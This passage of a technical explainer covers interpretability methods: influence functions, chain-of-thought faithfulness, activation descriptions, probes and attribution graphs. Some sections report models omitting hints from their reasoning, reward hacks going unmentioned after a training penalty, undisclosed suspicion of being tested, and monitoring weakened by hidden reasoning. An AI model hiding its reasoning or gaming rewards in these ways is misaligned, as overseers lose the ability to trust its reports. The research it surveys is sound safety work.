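For example, suppose a model has one parameter, the number it predicts for every input. We train it on the values 1, 2 and 6 to minimise half the squared error, and it settles on their average, 3. To estimate how much the 6 helped it predict a 5, we need the gradient on the 6, which is 3 − 6 = −3, and the gradient on the 5, which is 3 − 5 = −2. H is 1, so the influence is the product of the two gradients, 6. We divide this by the three training examples and predict that the error on the 5 would rise by 2 without the 6. If we retrain without the 6, the average falls to 1.5 and the error rises by about 4.1. The estimate has the right sign but is only about half the true size, because the formula assumes a small change and we removed a third of the data.

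This takes a great deal of computation and memory for real networks, because the Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, the Hessian would have about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries. Storing them would take about 60 petabytes, and inverting the matrix would be even harder.

Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways around this:

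- GradSim leaves the Hessian out and measures how similar the two gradients are.
- TrackStar replaces it with smaller tables that record how compressed gradients vary together.
- K-FAC approximates each layer's part of it using one table for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. In its standard form, a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs needs about 10 million entries instead of 5.6 trillion.

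Approximation is only one source of error. The formula assumes that training ended at a point of lowest error, but developers usually stop earlier. Randomness can also make two training runs of the same network give different results, which can hide the effect of removing one example. And if fifty web pages state a fact, removing any one of them may change nothing. Each page would then get a score near zero, although together they are the reason the model can state the fact.

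Researchers have nevertheless applied influence functions to quite large models. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2025) ranked five million training documents by their influence on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For mathematical questions, the most influential documents tended to demonstrate a method, for example in a formula or code, rather than contain the answer. The same documents often influenced several questions of the same type. This is some evidence that the models learned procedures rather than just repeating solutions. For factual questions, the top 500 documents included one that supported the answer in only 30–55% of cases.

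That low figure could mean that the method misses the documents that mattered, or that models learn facts partly from documents that don't state them. To find out, Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair saw all the data, while the other saw none of the sentences that a filter had identified as having some property, such as a grammatical construction. They then took the test questions that only the full model got right, where the removed sentences had apparently made the difference, and checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set.

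| Property | Right and wrong versions | Best influence method | Text search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Lower |
| Question order | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | At most 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | At most 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
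| Facts, mixed public-domain text | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | The same kind of pair | 26% | Lower |

An ordinary search for matching words found sentences with reflexive pronouns every time, while influence functions found them only 30% of the time. But many of the other sentences that influence functions returned were relevant in a different way. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could still help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". A low score in the table therefore doesn't always mean the method was wrong.

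Facts were harder to trace. Among the ten sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for a fact in the Wikipedia model, 66% mentioned only one of the fact's two subjects, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the rest were probably artefacts. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." often scored highly because the researchers had adjusted the scores in a way that gives extra weight to a name in a very short text.

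However, the retraining also suggests that models don't depend much on sentences that state a fact outright. After the researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both subjects, along with many that mentioned only one, the Wikipedia model's accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Removing data sometimes even improved a model's answers. Without "Warsaw" in the data, for example, a model could correctly choose Prague as the Czech capital because a competing answer was gone. There may therefore be no single document that we can name as the source of a fact.

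Whether these results apply to today's largest models is uncertain. K2-Horizon was trained on about 2,700 times as many tokens as the biggest of these models, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each version only once. Checking by retraining takes a lot of compute even on a small scale. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used at most about 100 million tokens and still needed about 5,700 GPU-hours. Its results supported influence functions, because removing the most influential sentences that didn't contain a construction hurt the model's performance on that construction more than removing the same number at random.

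The choice of method matters if money or blame depends on the result, as in a scheme to pay writers for the use of their work. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and present only the one that supports their claim.

Text matching is a simpler approach. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the trillions of tokens used to train the institute's OLMo models for passages that also appear in an answer. It looks for the longest exact matches, favours those least likely to be common phrases, and shows the documents they came from within seconds. Barez and colleagues class this as "verbatim" attribution. It can show that a model has copied a sentence, or that a false claim also appears on a web page.

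But a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The model might have written the same words without it, and the search misses any document that taught the model the same idea in other words. Outsiders can also run the search only if the training data is public, as it is for OLMo and K2-Horizon but not for Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic and OpenAI could search their own data, so the obstacle is institutional rather than technical.

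### Asking the model

When asked to explain an answer, a language model generates more text. Its training data contain many human explanations, so it can produce a plausible one whether or not it matches what happened inside the model. Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, is more promising because the model uses that text as input when it generates the answer, so the text can at least be part of the cause.

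To test whether a model's stated reasoning gives the real cause of its answer, researchers usually ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) biased multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to test whether the models' explanations would mention the bias. In one version, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). In the other, the user suggested an answer, and wrong suggestions lowered GPT-3.5's average accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations the researchers read for answers the bias favoured, only one mentioned the bias, and the others gave reasons to do with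 the question.

Neither of those models had been through the later kind of training, which rewards a model when its long reasoning reaches a correct answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested two that had. The prompts contained hints, such as a suggestion from the user or an answer hidden in the metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

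Later experiments make it hard to give a single rate at which a model acknowledges hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews one in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A developer who tested only harmful hints would think its reasoning was almost completely open. The rate also depends on which part of the output researchers read. The reasoning models in *Lie to Me* write a long "thinking" section and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about how the two can differ.

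Researchers can also change the reasoning itself. Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it to see whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same without most of the reasoning, the model probably didn't need the missing part. This tests whether the text affects the answer, while hints test whether the text leaves something out, so a model could easily pass one test and fail the other.

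Written reasoning can still be useful despite the failures with hints. A model can follow a hint such as "I think the answer is B" without writing anything down, but it may need to use text for a long calculation. K2-Horizon has 61 layers, which limits how many steps it can perform one after another before it has to produce a token. To perform more, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

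Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR (2025) tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. They gave models hints that had to be worked through in writing before they could be used, and the reasoning almost always revealed that the models were using them. METR's review of GPT-5's reasoning also caught many cases of cheating. A reviewer can catch cheating without a list of everything that influenced an answer if complicated plans usually leave traces in the text, but a clean transcript can't prove that there was no plan.

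Developers can damage this evidence without meaning to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run with a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly. Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

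Words related to hacking became 61% less common over the same period, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by how often it used words about hacking would have thought it was hacking less.

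In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. This was one small run that didn't produce a released model, and the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Models may also come to rely less on written reasoning. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), TechCrunch reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth". A recurrent-depth model generally passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token, so it can do more reasoning without writing it out. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, warned that this could make monitoring difficult or impossible, though the loss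 of evidence would depend on how much of the reasoning moves out of the text.

### Can models observe themselves?

A model can describe itself correctly without introspecting. If it says it tends to be cautious, it could be repeating descriptions of AI models in its training data. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) tried to rule this out with pairs of models. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second to predict the first model's behaviour from the same records. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it used information that wasn't in the records. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

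*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested self-reports more directly by changing a model's activations. Lindsey found a direction in the activations that corresponded to a concept, added it while the model processed an unrelated prompt, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, noticed and named the concept in about a fifth of trials with the best settings. It almost never reported an injected thought when Lindsey had injected nothing.

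These reports were sometimes accurate for the right reason, since the model couldn't have got the injected concept from the prompt. But a success rate of one in five is too low to rely on, and detecting an injected concept is a different task from explaining an ordinary answer. Circuit evidence shows that a Claude model can describe the schoolbook method of addition after using a different one.

### Putting activations into words

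Researchers can train a second model to describe the first model's activations instead of asking the first model to explain itself. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations included in their prompts. The training answers came from material the researchers already had, such as the system prompt or the text just before the activation. This gives researchers a clear way to check the models' answers, but only about things they can know independently.

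A trained oracle can also fail to report a concept that is present in an activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with such blind spots for particular concepts, so a "no" from an oracle is weak evidence that a concept is absent. Questions can also suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple changes to the wording moved scores by up to 10% in either direction.

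Their main method, the natural language autoencoder, doesn't need any questions. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives one activation vector and writes a description of it in English. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close, and researchers measure success by

share explained = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

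That goal doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. To get readable English, the researchers first trained both models on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. That gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The researchers also checked the descriptions in several other ways. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions suggested that it was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at the end of the first line. At sufficient strength, this changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". The described plan therefore had some causal connection to the output,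 although the edit didn't reliably control it.

The descriptions also helped researchers trace one behaviour to the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, as if the model had classified the user as a foreign speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with a reply in the original language, and they found such examples. These examples support the explanation much better than a plausible description could, because they came from the training data and not from the descriptions themselves.

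A description is harder to check when it concerns something nobody can observe, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made prompts more realistic and, separately, changed the activations linked to being tested. Signs of suspicion in the descriptions generally rose and fell as expected. They appeared in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own text. In ordinary use of Anthropic's coding tool, they appeared in two of 50 transcripts (4%), both from conversations about designing evaluations.

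The method can also miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model openly mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, so they may have missed the relevant ones. They treat the measure as a way to compare tests, not as the probability that the model believes it is being tested.

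Many statements in the descriptions are false. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. But researchers could check this only for claims about the text, which they could read themselves. They don't know whether the same patterns hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

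Critics doubt that accurately reconstructing an activation from a description shows that the description is right. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a description can pick out an activation without explaining it, much as a street address identifies a house without describing what happens inside. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training compares each description with one activation and does not require the description to rule out other accounts.

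Researchers tested this worry on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by starting the training with deliberately implausible summaries. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The two models had apparently learned a shared code in which false statements stood for particular activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, which barely affected reconstruction. That makes a code based on exact wording unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one based on false statements, because their meaning would survive translation.

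Evidence also conflicts on whether more training makes the descriptions less truthful. In Anthropic's experiments, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) used Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, and found that descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour but gained more unsupported details. The results may differ because the experiments used different models and measures. The same paper proposes training the pair on the whole range of activations that fit a description, instead of a single one, and reports that this slows the growth of unsupported details without making the descriptions less useful.

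In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested descriptions on questions an auditor might ask, such as whether a hint had misled a model or whether the model had made something up without saying so. Scores on all their tests improved early in the autoencoder's training, but some could fall again with longer training. A developer who watched only the reconstruction score could therefore keep training an autoencoder after it had become less useful for finding out why a model gave its answer.

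## How are a model's mechanisms found, and can the findings be trusted?

Even a correct English description of an activation leaves out how earlier layers produced it and what later layers do with it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to fill in those steps by finding the parts of a network that produce a behaviour and working out how they affect one another. Their tools range from classifiers that take minutes to train to additional networks with tens of millions of parts.

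### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To find out whether a language model represents the truth of a statement, for example, they run it on many true and false statements, record the residual stream at one layer, and fit a classifier to tell the two groups apart:

probability of "true" = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w has one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations contain the information in a fairly accessible form, since the probe can only take a weighted sum. The classifiers that distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts in the work on evaluation awareness were probes of this kind. Barez and colleagues date the peak of such studies to 2016–2019, when researchers found a great deal of information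 about grammar and meaning in language models' activations.

A model may never use the information that a probe finds. The vector for "elephant" identifies the word, so a probe could probably learn to read from it that the word has eight letters. That wouldn't show that any later layer uses the letter count.

*StefanHex's Shortform* points out that even when the model does use the information, the probe's weights may not show how the model represents it. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The model represents truth by adding t × (1, 0), where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and represents formality by adding s × (1, 1). The activation is then (t + s, s). The best probe for truth has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first leaves exactly t. But the model's own direction for truth is (1, 0), so adding a multiple of (1, −1) to make the model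 treat a false statement as true would also change the formality. The difference between the average activations for true and false statements gives the right direction here if truth and formality are uncorrelated.

### Swapping activations

Researchers test whether a model uses an activation by changing that activation and seeing what happens to the output. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another.

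For example, a model might complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the same prompt about Oakland with "Sacramento". Researchers save the activations from the Oakland run. They then run the Dallas prompt again, but at one layer and token they put in the saved activation and let the rest of the network carry on from there. If we define the score as the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Austin", the effect of the swap is

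effect = (score after swap − Dallas score) / (Oakland score − Dallas score)

If the score is −4 in the Dallas run, 4 in the Oakland run and 2 after the swap, the effect is 6/8, or 75%. Repeating this for every layer and token shows where, at each stage, the model holds the information that decides the answer.

This is much stronger evidence than a probe can give, but it has weaknesses. A model may compute the same thing along several paths, so changing one might do nothing even if it normally contributes. An edited activation may also be unlike any the model produces by itself, in which case the effect could be an artefact of the edit. And swapping a whole vector changes everything it represents, so the experiment shows where the information is but doesn't separate it from the rest of the vector's contents.

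### Circuits

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a particular computation. One of the best understood helps transformers repeat phrases. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model should predict "Sally". In small transformers, an attention head (one of several units that make up an attention layer) copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it, so the vector for "Sally" records that "Aunt" came before. At the second "Aunt", a head in a later layer attends to "Sally" because its vector contains that record, and raises the probability of "Sally" as the next token. Researchers call the later head an induction head.

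In larger models, an attention head or MLP layer usually does many unrelated things, so a circuit made of these parts explains little. Neurons are smaller, but many in language models also respond to several unrelated things, which is why much of the field moved to features found by a second network.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector, rewrites it as a long list of features that are mostly zero, and then tries to rebuild the vector from the list. In its basic form it computes

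f = max(0, W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

where h is the original activation, f is the list of features and ĥ is the reconstruction. One autoencoder for GPT-2 small turns a vector of 768 numbers into 24,576 features. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the strength of each active feature. A higher λ gives fewer active features, which are easier to interpret, but a worse reconstruction. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most, or have a language model do so.

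The penalty also shrinks the values of the features that stay active. Suppose an activation has length 5 along a single feature's unit-length direction. Training minimises (5 − f)² + λf, where f is the feature's value and λ is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at f = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 2, the value is 4 instead of 5, so the reconstruction is too small even though the autoencoder has found the right feature.

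A transcoder has the same structure but a different target. It receives the input to an MLP layer and tries to predict the layer's output, so it replaces a computation and not just the description of a vector. Anthropic's researchers built a version that spans layers, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer ℓ is

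ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a_ℓ′, summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

where a_ℓ′ is the list of features at layer ℓ′. The sparsity penalty is

λ Σ tanh(c ‖W_dec,i‖ aᵢ)

summed over every feature i in every layer, where ‖W_dec,i‖ is the combined size of the feature's output weights and c is a constant. The tanh function rises steeply near zero and then levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs barely more than a moderately active one. The penalty therefore comes closer to counting active features and shrinks the strong ones less. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

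### From features to an attribution graph

To build a replacement model, researchers swap the transcoder in for Haiku's MLP layers. To study one prompt, they then fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the vectors at the values Haiku computed for that prompt. They also add back any difference between the transcoder's prediction and the true MLP output as an "error node", which affects later features but is itself unexplained.

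With all of this fixed, the features affect one another in a simple way. Before its threshold is applied, the input to a feature t is just a sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

contribution of s to t = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the earlier node and w is the strength of the connection on this prompt. An attribution graph draws the nodes as dots and the contributions as lines. Even a short prompt can have millions of lines, so software removes those that matter least to the output. By default this cuts the number of nodes by about a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. A typical pruned graph still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of lines, and researchers group related features by hand to get a diagram that a person can follow.

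The error nodes make the adjusted replacement model's output exactly match Haiku's on the prompt. This match is built in, so it isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way. A graph is a set of hypotheses, and researchers test them by changing the same features inside Haiku itself.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for the question about Dallas in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", and a more direct one from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This changed little other than the U.S. state, unlike swapping the whole activation vector.

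### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is the clearest example because researchers ran every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, 10,000 in all, and plotted which ones activated each feature.

For "36+59=", the graph contained several parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate size of each number lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. Another path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for adding two numbers with those endings, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also found a path of intermediate precision. The paths combine near the end of the network to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

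The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Some intermediate step of this kind is necessary, because a single feature can't recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. Suppose one tried to respond to every pair that adds up to 5. Its input is a contribution p from the first number plus a contribution q from the second, and it is active when the total is above zero. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, then

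[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] > 0

But the same four terms can be regrouped as [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]. At least one of those brackets must be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

To test the graph, the researchers set groups of features in Haiku to the negative of their usual values. Suppressing "ends in 6" disrupted the whole last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. Suppressing the features for approximate size did the reverse. This is good evidence that the two paths are separate.

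The graph predicted which part of the answer would change, but not what it would change to. An answer of 98 would make sense if Haiku had added 9 and 9 in the last place, but then suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6, and it gave 91.

The strongest evidence that the "6 plus 9" feature is a real part of Haiku comes from text that doesn't look like arithmetic. For instance, the feature is active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, and adding 36 to 1959, the year before, gives the correct year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, as it should if the feature does what its label describes.

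Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. Its explanation was that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as in the shorter prompt, so Haiku hadn't switched to the schoolbook method. The explanation is partly right, since Haiku does use a memorised result for 6 + 9. But the paths they found have no carrying step, and the explanation leaves out the estimate of the answer's size. Lindsey and colleagues think the explanation differs from the computation because a model learns to add and learns to explain addition through separate processes.

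Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition in language models differently. They started from how models represent numbers and found evidence for a version of the "clock" method seen in small networks. Some of Haiku's features fit that description because they track the last digit, which can be treated as a position on a ten-hour clock, but features for sums that start with particular digits don't fit.

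### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves and didn't set a standard for what counted as insight. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they wrote that even in those cases they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Some of the failures have a clear cause. The method copies Haiku's attention patterns instead of explaining them, so it can miss the most important step. For the prompt about Aunt Sally, the graph shows that Haiku predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why it picked out that word. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, Haiku answers B, and the graph traces this to the token after "(B)" without showing how Haiku identified 1945 as the correct year.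 Haiku also refused a disguised request for password-stealing software, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

A graph also leaves out inactive features, even though their inactivity may explain the model's output. For example, features for familiar names suppress Haiku's "can't answer" features. To explain why Haiku makes up an answer about an unfamiliar person, researchers have to find out why the "can't answer" features stayed off. They found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but they first had to suspect that something like it existed.

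The labels researchers give to features can also be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues looked only at ordinary text, they mistook the "6 plus 9" feature for one that responds to any sum ending in 5. They could correct this by plotting all 10,000 sums. Nobody can list every possible input for a feature that seems to be about harmful requests, so a similar mistake would be much harder to notice.

### How much the replacement leaves out

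The largest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, averaged across layers, compared with about 11.5% for a smaller 18-layer model. Small errors at each layer build up when researchers run the replacement model without error nodes to correct it. The 18-layer replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. However, the test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

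*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated that inserting an early sparse autoencoder into a language model, even at a single layer, usually made the model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The best result Bushnaq knew of, from an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4, was equivalent to training with about a tenth of the compute.

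Papers often reported such results as "loss recovered", which makes them look much better. Someone replying to Bushnaq gave an example. Suppose a model's average prediction error is 2, and erasing the residual stream partway through raises it to 13. With an autoencoder inserted, the error is 3. The share recovered is then

(13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 91%

But an error of 2 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about e⁻², or 14%, and an error of 3 means about 5%. The percentage is high mainly because the baseline is a model that barely works.

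A replacement could also be accurate for the wrong reasons. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to features in the replacement and in the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences grew over more layers, especially in the size of the effects. This suggests that a link in the graph between features in nearby layers is more trustworthy than a long chain through the network. Individual influences in the graph still predicted fairly well which features would affect which others in the original, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

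### What paraphrases do to the features

The checks so far used ordinary text. An auditor who relies on features to spot dangerous requests also needs those features to stay reasonably stable when someone rewords a request. Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested this in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* on autoencoders and transcoders for five families of small open models.

They compared the 20 most active features for an original sentence with the 20 most active after a change in wording, using the Jaccard index:

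J = features in both lists / features in either list

If the lists share k features, J = k / (40 − k), so lists that share half their features score 1/3. A minor change replaced one word with a synonym from WordNet, a dictionary database. A medium change replaced every content word before the word under study, and a major change had a language model rewrite the sentence. The table gives the overlap averaged over layers.

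| Model | Replacement | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
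| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

After a minor change, the lists shared about 11 of 20 features for GPT-2's autoencoder and about 17 or 18 for Gemma 2's. In the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, the overlap fell by 73%, to 0.27, after a minor change and by 95%, to 0.05, after a major one. Ladner and Althoff highlight these drops, but none of the other eight replacements did as badly. They also deliberately looked for bad cases, so the figures measure how far the features can change rather than how much a typical rewording changes them.

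Their opening example needs even more caution, because no actual sentence had the effect it shows. In the example, an autoencoder's biology-related features disappear from a request about culturing a sample after a harmless change of synonym. They produced this result by searching the space around the activations of real paraphrases for the point that suppressed those features most.

Unstable features may reflect a change in how the model processes the new sentence rather than a flaw in the replacement. In the experiments on GPT-2, the model itself changed its next-token prediction on 21% of minor paraphrases. But the model's own instability probably doesn't explain everything, because GPT-2's autoencoder and transcoder describe the same model, and one kept far fewer of its features than the other. Some of that gap could arise because they take different activations as input. Gemma 2 shows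 the opposite pattern, so neither kind of replacement is generally more stable.

Ladner and Althoff tried to separate the two causes by measuring the replacement's error directly. For every activation h in a small region around a sentence, they looked for a number δ that the largest error in any coordinate never exceeds:

|MLP(h) − transcoder(h)| ≤ δ

For an autoencoder, h takes the place of MLP(h). Software for verifying neural networks can prove such a bound for the whole region, which no finite number of tests could do. In GPT-2, the gap grew in later layers. Training an autoencoder specifically to reduce this gap lowered the proven bound by about 90% at one layer. Even then, the researchers could guarantee that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive every change in the region, which they attribute mostly to GPT-2's instability. The proofs cover one layer at a time because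 the software can't yet handle the whole model.

### More than one explanation

More than one circuit can pass every test. If a model computes an answer along two paths and either is enough, two research groups could publish different circuits for the same behaviour. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough that they could list every possible explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Nobody can list every explanation for a large model, so researchers usually don't know how many alternatives they have missed.

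Ladner and Althoff cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders trained on the same model and the same data learn different features. A feature's absence from one autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

Bushnaq argues that there may be no single correct list of a model's features, even in principle. For example, a model might represent a thousand animals using fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Some of its circuits look up facts about elephants, while others use size for animals, houses and economies alike. If we describe the activations as a list of animals, the circuits for facts about animals look simple, but any circuit that uses size has a thousand connections. Describing them as a list of attributes reverses the problem, and using both lists counts everything twice. Bushnaq concludes that researchers should look for the computations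 first and infer the features from what those computations read and write.

Ladner and Althoff also cite a result by Heap and colleagues that casts doubt on readable features as a measure of success. Autoencoders trained on language models with random parameters had readability scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on real models. A random network has learned nothing, so at least some of the readable patterns must come from the text or the autoencoder. Some saliency maps for image classifiers failed in a similar way. The result doesn't undermine experiments like the one with the *Polymer* citation, because changing a feature has predictable effects on the output only if the model uses something like that feature.

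### Results on practical tasks

Researchers can test whether an explanation is useful without settling which explanation is right. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and described the results in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had expected classifiers built on a few readable features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Autoencoders also worked poorly for making models forget things. They were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a person. When researchers already knew what they were looking for, collecting examples of it and using simpler methods worked better.

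Simple methods have limits too. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) set up a competition to predict from a model's internals whether it would still solve a mathematics problem after the problem was altered. The paper also tested two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model as starting points for competitors to beat. A probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The results varied by about 8 and 10 percentage points respectively, so the probe may have been little better than chance.

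### Useful tools or full understanding

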